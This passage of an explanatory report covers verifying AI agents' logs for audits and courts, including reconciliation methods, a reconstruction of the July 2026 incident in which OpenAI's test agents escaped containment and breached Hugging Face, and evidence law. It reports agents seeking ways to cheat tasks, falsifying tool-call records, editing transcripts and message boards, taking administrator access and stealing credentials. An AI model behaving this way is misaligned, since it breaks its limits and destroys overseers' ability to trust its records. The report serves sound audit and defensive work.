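|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration can't show what the agent sent |
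| B | An email on which all three logs agree. A person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the claim also covers all the others |
| C | An email that the gateway delivered after somebody confirmed it in the agent's chat interface. The server's complete log has no grant for it | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email whose log entry names no grant. The server's log for that hour was lost when the organisation moved its storage | Undecidable for this email |
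| E | An agent's log that passes its signature and hash-chain checks and lists three emails. The gateway lists four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state C, a person may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it, but the only record of the click comes from the agent's own interface, and the policy requires a grant. The verdict therefore shows that the email broke the policy, not that the person objected to sending it. The same applies if the firm's harness writes "approved by finance manager" beside a payment and the approval system has no matching entry.

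In state D, the auditor again can't find a grant, but the log that should contain it is gone, so a grant may have existed. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping and leave the verdict on the email open.

State E shows that even a verified log can leave an email unexplained. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The auditor can't tell which, because the gateway recorded only the account. The auditor might have been able to tell if the gateway had also recorded which program sent each email.

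### Why hashes cannot show that nothing is missing

In state E, nobody outside the organisation had a checkpoint of the agent's log, so somebody could have removed the fourth email and recomputed the chain. A witness would have exposed that. But it would not have helped if the agent had never logged the email, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no seal on the agent's own entries could. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month:

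| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a and b | a, b and c |
| Emails with a valid grant | a and b | a and b |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |
| Agent's log | a and b | a and b |
| Hashes, signatures and checkpoints of that log | Valid | Valid, and identical to the first |
| Mail gateway's log | a and b | a, b and c |

1. In the second history, the agent sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of its log.
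2. The log therefore contains the same entries in both histories, with the same hashes, signatures and checkpoints.
3. An auditor who reads only these records sees exactly the same thing in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
5. A rule that never gives a wrong answer must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

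The two logs are identical, so even a more intelligent auditor couldn't use them to tell the histories apart. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help either, because the proof doesn't depend on any weakness in the hash function. The auditor needs a record that differs between the histories, such as the gateway's.

The same argument applies to approvals. If only the harness records them, a manager's approval of a payment and a false approval generated by the harness can leave identical records.

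A claim about "every" email is much easier to refute than to support. To refute it, the auditor needs one email that the agent certainly sent and a grant log that is complete for the period when somebody could have approved that email. All the other records can be missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation, including one that nobody suspects. An honest organisation with poor records may therefore be unable to prove that it followed its policy.

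### What the proof assumes

The most important assumption Zhao and colleagues make is that the gateway and the authorisation server accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent and the team running it can't alter those records. If the firm's infrastructure agents administered the gateway, its log would also come from the party under audit, and the proof would apply to both logs together.

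They also assume that the audited party may leave out actions but never records one that did not happen. Real harnesses can do both, and Dai and colleagues made one add a false statement. An agent that could write to a shared log might invent a violation and blame it on another agent. The auditor should therefore confirm with the gateway or the bank that a payment took place before using it to contradict a claim.

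A third assumption is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. An agent with a manager's password could make this assumption false, and so could the manager. Brandes (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026) points out that a false record of a decision can pass every mechanical check. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al., in which some respondents described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them.

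Even if all these assumptions hold, the proof shows only that a second writer is necessary. Supporting a claim also requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested their method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### A daily routine for the firm

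Suppose that 20,000 of the firm's 10 million daily entries are payments, and that the firm's independent custodian does the checking on its own machines. The custodian could go through these steps each day:

1. **Check that the log has only grown.** The custodian gets yesterday's and today's checkpoints from the witnesses and verifies the consistency proof between them. If the proof fails, it preserves both versions of the log before doing anything else.
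2. **Check that the second writer was running.** *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate program that must sign every call an agent makes with a credential. The program also sends out a signed "heartbeat", so anyone who stops it leaves a visible gap. If the firm's gateway sent one every ten seconds, the custodian would expect 8,640 a day.
3. **Match the agents' log with the gateway's log in both directions.** A payment that appears only in the gateway's log is missing from the agents' log. One that appears only in the agents' log either never reached the gateway, went round it, or never happened.
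4. **Match the gateway's log with the bank's statement.** If the bank made a payment for the firm that the gateway never saw, there is a way round the gateway.
5. **Match each payment above £5,000 with an approval.** The approval must be earlier and must name the same amount and account.
6. **Investigate whatever doesn't match.** The custodian records the explanation and the evidence for it, and leaves the case open if there is none.

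The custodian has to match individual payments as well as totals. If the agents' log omits one real payment and includes one invented payment, both logs will still show 20,000.

Many mismatches will have mundane causes. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU financial regulator, oversees a much larger exercise of this kind, in which both sides of a trade often report it. Trade repositories receive about 53 million new or updated derivatives records a day, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026).

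In separate data on share trades, some identifiers failed to match because one side had removed the leading zeros. Some timestamps differed by about an hour, which ESMA attributes to badly set clocks, and others by less than seven seconds, which it attributes to network delays. The firm can avoid the first problem by treating identifiers as text. It should also wait for the next day's records before marking a payment made just before midnight as unmatched.

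A mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong. ESMA says that when two parties report different numbers of trades, it can't assign the error to one of them in advance, so regulators may have to contact both. The custodian likewise shouldn't assume that the gateway is right. If a payment appears in the agents' log and the bank's records but not in the gateway's, the gateway probably missed it.

Reporting errors can also be slow to fix. National regulators followed up 228 problems in derivatives reports, and a year later the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems.

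### Recording what each check covered

A check can be correct and still cover less than its reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state its scope, including whether the observation finished, what set of things it came from, and what it left out and why.

The idea came from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which runs the register of web pages with the truncated readings. Hillier had to exclude 82 of the register's 3,413 addresses because their readings might have been incomplete, including the 74 that stopped at the size limit. If somebody changed the part of a page beyond that limit, the hash would stay the same, and a signature or a witness wouldn't reveal the change.

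The declared scope for one day of the firm's payment check might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the observation finish? | Gateway log: yes. Bank statement: no, the download stopped at 18:00 |
| What set did it come from? | All payments that agents sent through the gateway on 1 December |
| What did it leave out, and why? | 140 payments after 18:00, because the statement was incomplete. Payments that staff made by hand, because the claim covers only agents |

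The custodian could then report on payments up to 18:00 but would have to fetch the rest of the statement before reporting on the evening. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule, a record without a declared scope can support conclusions only about the part that somebody observed.

The register also shows why a check has to compare contents. Of the 298 pages whose hash changed between readings, 294 kept the same number of bytes, so a program that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. Changing a payment record from £8,200 to £9,200 would also leave its length the same.

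A person should read some of these declarations, because software can easily accept an empty one. Brandes tested an automatic format check on 164 faulty versions of three made-up decision records. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted the rest. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were blank.

### How checking fails

Format changes cause many false alarms. The EU introduced a new format for derivatives reports in 2024, and in mid-2024 ESMA could find no matching report for about 30% of records. By the end of 2025, the figure was still 10–12%. If 10% of the firm's payments failed to match, people would have 2,000 cases to investigate every day.

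False alarms can also hide real omissions. Dai and colleagues used a script to look for missing messages in a text export of one harness's records. The export software had changed how some characters were written, and the script reported between 7 and 36 messages missing from each of 28 unaltered records. When the researchers removed a message from each of eight of these records, the count rose for only three. After they decoded the export properly, the check found all eight omissions and raised no false alarms.

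Before the firm installs a new version of its harness, the custodian should therefore run the comparison on a day's records in the new format with a few entries removed. It should publish both the number of omissions found and the number of false alarms, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend, because a program could find every omission by flagging everything.

The firm's own agents write and install its checking program, so they could rig the result. The program could also fail by accident. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. A checking program with the same fault would run normally and find nothing.

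The program that checks claims against the log should report how many rules it loaded and how many records it read. The custodian should also plant test errors without telling the agents.

An auditor who finds no violations in a log can't conclude that none occurred, because the log may be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* gives an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the second attempt, the auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get round the policy. The paper suggests that the recorder may need to mark the start and end of each stage, so that a reader can distinguish a stage that didn't happen from one that wasn't recorded.

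If an undecidable verdict carries no penalty, a firm that has broken its own policy does better to lose the log than to produce it. The firm's insurer could counter this incentive by writing a charge for missing records into the contract, such as a higher excess on any claim they affect. The firm would then pay for the gap without anyone having to treat it as proof of a violation.

When there are 20,000 payments a day, comparing a random 20 with the bank's records is a good way to find common faults, but it can't support a claim about every payment. If only one payment had no approval, the sample would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. A sample of 300 with no violations would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of payments broke the rule, but that could still mean nearly 200 violations a day.

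Software therefore has to match every payment, and people should review the ones it can't match. They should also review a few that it did match, because all four records would match even if a manager had approved a payment to a fraudulent account before the agent sent it.

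## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident from disputed records

After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, investigators had to work with whatever records the parties happened to have, whereas the firm's custodian knows in advance which records it will compare.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards off, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers 9 to 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July.

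### Who held which records

| Holder | Records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts, including their reasoning; the messages they sent each other; internal security logs | Agents falsified parts of some transcripts and gained administrator rights over the service that held their messages |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its data-processing machines and its public interface | They show what reached Hugging Face, but not who sent it or why |
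| A customer of the cloud company Modal, which had rented a code sandbox there | Logs that the agents left in the sandbox when they used it as a base | The agents had full control of the sandbox, and Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs |
| A user of a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Files and stolen credentials that the agents had put in the user's account | It holds only what the agents chose to put there |

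Hugging Face's logs provided a second, separate record of the same actions, although nobody had planned it. The logs alone could not identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed them to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know which model the system used.

OpenAI had evidence of misbehaviour by its agents but did not know about the victim. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

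On 20 July, OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials they had found among the files from the storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and its investigation had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar account, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The match between the companies' findings is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because each company made its findings before the two shared information.

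### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's summary of its method. It comes down to four steps:

1. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox.
2. It linked those logs to individual commands and to answers that the agents had submitted in OpenAI's test.
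3. It matched the actions with its own platform logs.
4. It used an AI model to decode most of the data that the agents had disguised.

The resulting timeline contains about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The sandbox's logs are weak evidence for an action unless Hugging Face's own logs contain a matching entry.

Not every action could have such a match. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 3,779 of the actions, about a fifth, happened on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing. Hugging Face's own logs can presumably confirm few of these. The total number of actions is also a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only those it recovered.

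Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable at first. noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter as many stolen passwords and keys as Hugging Face found after working out how the agents had encoded them. Even a complete, unaltered log can mislead an investigator who doesn't realise that part of it is encoded.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident. A custodian that promises to help with investigations should do the same, and test the model on realistic evidence.

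Hugging Face also reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmark's challenges and solutions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs under review does not prove that no data was extracted.

Two examples show why the scope matters:

- **Data:** noze reports that network logs ruled out bulk extraction in connection with an internal database. OpenAI lists four private code repositories that agents downloaded, along with data from Hugging Face's cloud storage.
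- **Code:** noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, meaning changes or separate versions of its code. OpenAI describes an agent that modified a private repository and proposed a change, on a branch that somebody later deleted.

The accounts may be compatible, since Hugging Face may have been describing only one database and the code that remained after the clean-up. But a reader who saw only its negative findings might think that the agents had taken and changed less than they did.

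### What METR and Redwood Research could see

Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning or most of their messages to each other, but three outside researchers could. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

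They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

During the first visit, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They needed to know what the search had missed, so on their second visit they took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found the transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts it had selected covered roughly 30% of the activity.

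For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search this time, looking for any transcript that mentioned the board. It supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers tested the combined set with 100 random messages. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that had produced the message, and for six more they found a likely author. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that most of the gaps came from cut-off transcripts and resets of the agents' machines.

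This resembles a custodian's check of one log against another, except that OpenAI held both records. It could reveal that an agent's transcript was missing, but not if the agent's messages were also missing from the copy of the board.

#### Times and counts

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates agree well with OpenAI's later report. For example, they put the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and the report puts it at 04:38.

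The two reports differ on some numbers. Both describe an agent that found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues say it found two credentials and OpenAI says 14. They may have counted at different points, though outsiders can't check.

#### Relying on a model that took part

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. The agents doing the reading made many mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart.

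Wijk and colleagues also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's description of a malicious code change was deceptive. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, an audit that relies on the model under investigation would score 0 for shared components. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another company's model.

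### Falsified tool calls and the investigators' confidence

Many agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. OpenAI was not using such a grader, but some agents learned to make the record of a tool call differ from what had happened. The researchers found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they found was a small test that was easy to recognise.

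The falsifications still reduced the researchers' confidence in the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the researchers found them only on the third visit. The later search also missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably higher.

The researchers looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They accept that a successful attempt might leave no trace, but they would have expected some intermediate cases if agents had got that far. They also found agents trying to edit earlier parts of their transcripts. None seemed to have succeeded by 13 July, though the researchers could not rule out that some had.

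OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The discrepancy may arise because OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs. Or OpenAI may mean only that no agent altered a log after it was written. In that case, a log could still accurately preserve a false result, and checking its hash chain would not reveal the problem. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

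The message board record is also in doubt, because agents gained administrator access to the service that held it on 13 July and again on 19 July, before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. The researchers found agents that had tried to edit or delete messages, but none that had succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, partly because the agents had little reason to. But the researchers had no transcripts from the second period of access, so they could not check what the agents did then.

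OpenAI's internal security records may have been exposed too. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to change monitoring records.

### The dispute over access

The main objection to the METR and Redwood investigation is that OpenAI set its terms. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. It also supplied the evidence and the free credits used for the AI analysis.

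The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The scope left out:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation;
- the later compromise of OpenAI's systems;
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

The researchers also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited published extracts to 30 in total, so the published version paraphrases others.

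Wijk and colleagues answer part of this objection on the first page, where they state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the credits. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, and nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth. The company also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The researchers consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

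The investigators also disclose a remaining conflict of interest. They knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They say they stand by their conclusions anyway.

The statement about redactions covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not evidence that the researchers never received. On 6 July, for example, OpenAI replaced the service that held an earlier message board, and it told the researchers that this had erased the messages. They saw only one transcript from before that date, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

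However, OpenAI also says that it preserved the old service's storage when it took the service offline, and its timeline includes messages from May and June, so at least some of the earlier evidence probably still exists. Wijk and colleagues could only ask for it, because they had no enforceable right to demand access.

### Which findings have more than one source

| Finding | Whose records support it |
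|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's, with files from the storage account |
| The main course of the intrusion | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's, with the sandbox logs |
| About 17,600 actions | Hugging Face's and the sandbox logs, though not every action appears in both |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | OpenAI's alone |
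| Why the agents attacked | OpenAI's alone |
| About 7% of transcripts contain falsified tool calls | OpenAI's alone |
| What OpenAI's staff knew before 20 July | OpenAI's alone |

METR and Redwood investigated the agents independently, but they relied on OpenAI's transcripts. If those transcripts were wrong in a way that left no sign, the researchers would have reached the wrong conclusion too.

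Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' reasoning, reached a different view. They had an AI agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, and about 30 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

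This is probably the better account, because Hugging Face could not see the reasoning. But the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. Hugging Face can't confirm or refute the result from its own logs.

Somebody could still partly check the falsified transcripts against Hugging Face's logs, by testing whether every action against Hugging Face in the transcripts also appears in the logs, and vice versa. This would not reveal false records of what an agent did on OpenAI's own machines, but it would test the part of the record that matters most to Hugging Face.

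OpenAI is now adding monitoring sensors to its research machines and extending automated checks of agents' reasoning and actions to training and tests of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a check detects something worrying. OpenAI says the new checks would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These changes should produce more evidence and get people to notice it sooner. But OpenAI's published plan does not include an outside custodian or witness for the records, so it would not meet the conditions for independent custody. Even one hash of the message board, sent to an outsider on 12 July, would have let Wijk and colleagues test whether agents had later changed the messages it covered.

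## Getting a log accepted as evidence in court

The METR and Redwood Research investigators could only ask OpenAI for evidence, whereas a party to a lawsuit can ask a court to order the other side to hand over its logs. But whoever relies on a log has to persuade a judge to admit it and a judge or jury to believe it.

Suppose the £8,200 went to a fraudster, and the supplier sues the illustrative firm in a US federal court for the unpaid invoice. The firm offers its log to show that the agent changed the bank account after an email from the supplier's own address. The court will want to know:

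- whether the file really is the firm's log for that day;
- whether the process that produced it records events accurately;
- whether anyone changed it afterwards.

To answer the first of these, the firm needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the firm says it is, under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The supplier can't keep the log out just by pointing out that the firm's agents could have edited it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019). The appeal court in that case upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

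The supplier therefore needs some sign, such as a failed hash check, that somebody changed this particular log. An ordinary log may contain no such sign even if an agent has rewritten it, so the supplier is better off if the firm's log is tamper-evident.

### The US rules that apply to logs

Four federal rules matter most:

| Rule | What a party has to show | What the other side can still dispute |
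|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | That a process or system produces an accurate result | Whether it did so on the day in question |
| 803(6) | That somebody with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event, and that the business regularly keeps such records | Whether the source or the method is trustworthy |
| 902(13) | The same as 901(b)(9), but with a qualified person's written certificate instead of a witness | Whether the information is reliable |
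| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original, usually because their hashes match | Whether the original was accurate, or had already changed |

A certificate under the last rule proves only that the file did not change between the examiner's copying it and the trial. If an infrastructure agent changes £8,200 to £820 before the file is copied, the original and the copy both contain £820 and their hashes match.

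Some lawyers also think that Rule 901(b)(9) mistakenly treats proof of accuracy as a way to prove authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026 to see what would happen if the rule were abolished. The committee's reporter had warned that abolishing it could make simple machine records harder to authenticate. In its 2026 draft on AI evidence, the committee says that neither this rule nor a certificate under Rule 902(13) is enough to show that an AI system's conclusions are reliable.

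Rule 803(6) is an exception to the ban on hearsay, which generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true. The ban covers statements by people, so an entry that software generates by itself, such as the time of a payment and the bank's reference number, probably needs no exception. A manager's note in the log that reads "phoned supplier, new account confirmed" does need one, and would qualify if the manager wrote it promptly as a regular part of the job. The exception should not apply if an agent made up the note, because nobody with knowledge supplied the information.

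The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to extend the hearsay ban to statements by AI. As Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains, no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal, an agent's final report that it had checked an invoice would presumably be hearsay. Courts would then have to decide whether a tool call in a log is also a statement or just an action.

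### Who can certify a process that agents run

A certificate under Rule 902(13) has to contain what its signer would otherwise testify to. At the firm, the obvious signer is one of the two engineers, who could explain how the harness is supposed to work. But coding agents maintain the harness and infrastructure agents set its logging configuration, so the engineer may not know which version was running on the day of the payment, or whether that version failed to log changes to supplier records. If the engineer learned these things only by asking an agent, the supplier's lawyer will quickly discover that through questioning.

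An AI agent can't sign the certificate, because the rule requires a person. That requirement makes sense because a person who signs a false certificate risks prosecution.

The firm could divide the certification among people who each know one part of the process. The outside operator of the payment gateway could certify the gateway's log, and the bank could certify its statement. The independent custodian's staff could certify when each entry arrived and that the stored copy has not changed since.

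The engineer then has to show that the harness was reliable, using evidence that doesn't come from the agents. The custodian's planted test errors and daily comparisons with the gateway's log would help. If those checks found every planted omission in the weeks before and after the payment, the engineer would have reason to believe that the harness was recording payments accurately at the time. The checks wouldn't show whether it accurately recorded types of event that nobody had tested.

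### Proposed Rule 707 and AI-generated evidence

The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 for cases in which a party offers an AI system's output without an expert witness. If the output would count as expert testimony coming from a human, the party would have to show that the output more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. According to the committee's revised draft of May 2026, making that showing ordinarily requires an expert.

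Rule 707 would probably not apply to a log entry for a payment, because the entry is not an expert opinion. It could well apply to an AI model's analysis of a log, such as the classification of 100 agents' motives in the Hugging Face investigation. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts should consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A party that uses AI to search a log should therefore keep a log of the search.

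The proposal has stalled. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments until February 2026. The comments were mixed. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and others said courts needed a rule now, especially in criminal cases.

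On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the draft and to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Utah already has its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

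A second draft, Rule 901(c), could matter more for logs. The committee wrote it for deepfakes, but the draft's definition of AI-generated content includes text. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. If the harness's log contained "approved by finance manager" and a second writer's record did not, the supplier could use the mismatch to start such an inquiry. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with deepfakes.

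### When the log is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court can do when a party has lost electronic records. The court has to work through several questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the records because it was involved in a lawsuit or expected one?
2. Did it lose them because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Can anyone restore the records or replace them from another source? If so, the rule allows no sanction.
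4. Did the loss harm the other side? If it did, the court may order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing log, but nothing more than necessary.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the records' use in the lawsuit? Only then may the court presume that the records were unfavourable, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the whole case against that party.

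Even gross negligence is not enough for the sanctions in the last step. The drafters of the current rule, which dates from 2015, were thinking of people who destroy records. Suppose the supplier's lawyer has written to the firm, and an infrastructure agent then deletes the log for November:

| Why the agent deleted the log | What the supplier would have to prove for the severe sanctions |
|---|---|
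| A manager told it to | The manager's instruction and motive |
| A manager knew that it would and let it happen | What the manager knew and wanted |
| It applied a six-month retention setting that everyone had forgotten | Probably impossible, because nobody intended anything |
| It decided by itself to protect the firm | That an agent can have the required intent, and that its intent counts as the firm's |

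The last case is a realistic concern, since most of the models in Rivasseau and Fung's invented scenario suppressed evidence to benefit a company. A court can treat an employee's intent as the employer's, but an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. If courts never treated an agent's deletion of evidence as intentional, a firm could benefit from agents that destroy evidence without being asked. If they always did, a firm could lose a case because of a malfunction it had tried hard to prevent.

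It is probably better to look at what people did. A manager who learns of the dispute and leaves an agent with the power to delete the log has made a choice, particularly if the agent has deleted evidence before. The agent's transcript might mention the lawsuit, but the transcript is weak evidence of the manager's motive, and the agent may have been able to edit it.

*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a federal magistrate judge decided on 2 December 2026. The defendant, Alan Tillman, had let an AI coding program read Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the safeguards that a court order required. He argued that the files had never left his own drive, but the judge held that giving the program access to them broke the order. The case was not about lost records or intent, so it doesn't settle how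 a court should apply Rule 37(e).

In criminal cases, US prosecutors still have to find a person with the required state of mind. The Justice Department issued guidance on 3 December 2026 for assessing companies that use AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not create criminal liability by itself, but that delegating a task to AI does not protect a company from it.

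The guidance also tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told the AI and what it did, whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. The guidance creates no new legal duty, but a company whose agents control every copy of the log would find these questions hard to answer.

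Rule 37(e) also applies only to records that once existed. If the harness never recorded the change to the supplier's bank account, the supplier has no remedy under the rule. The supplier also has none if the firm deleted the entry on its normal schedule before the firm had reason to expect a lawsuit.

### Crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to get records from a manufacturer that is also the defendant. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driving system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, most of it punitive damages.

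The Washington Post reported after the verdict that the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find it. A hacker working with the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Tesla denied acting improperly.

The plaintiffs were fortunate that the car's computer had survived and that the deleted data was still recoverable. If an independent custodian had received the same upload, the plaintiffs could have asked for it in 2019 without having to prove anything about Tesla's intentions.

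### The Post Office Horizon case

The consequences were much worse in Britain, where courts convicted people based on records that a supplier could change. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters itself. Horizon evidence reportedly led to more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). In May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed convictions from that period.

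English law made these prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was working properly before a criminal court could rely on its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after the Law Commission recommended repeal (Computer Weekly). The courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

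According to EWI, a British body for expert witnesses, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But the subpostmasters rarely had the evidence to rebut the presumption, because Fujitsu held the detailed records. For years the Post Office also denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

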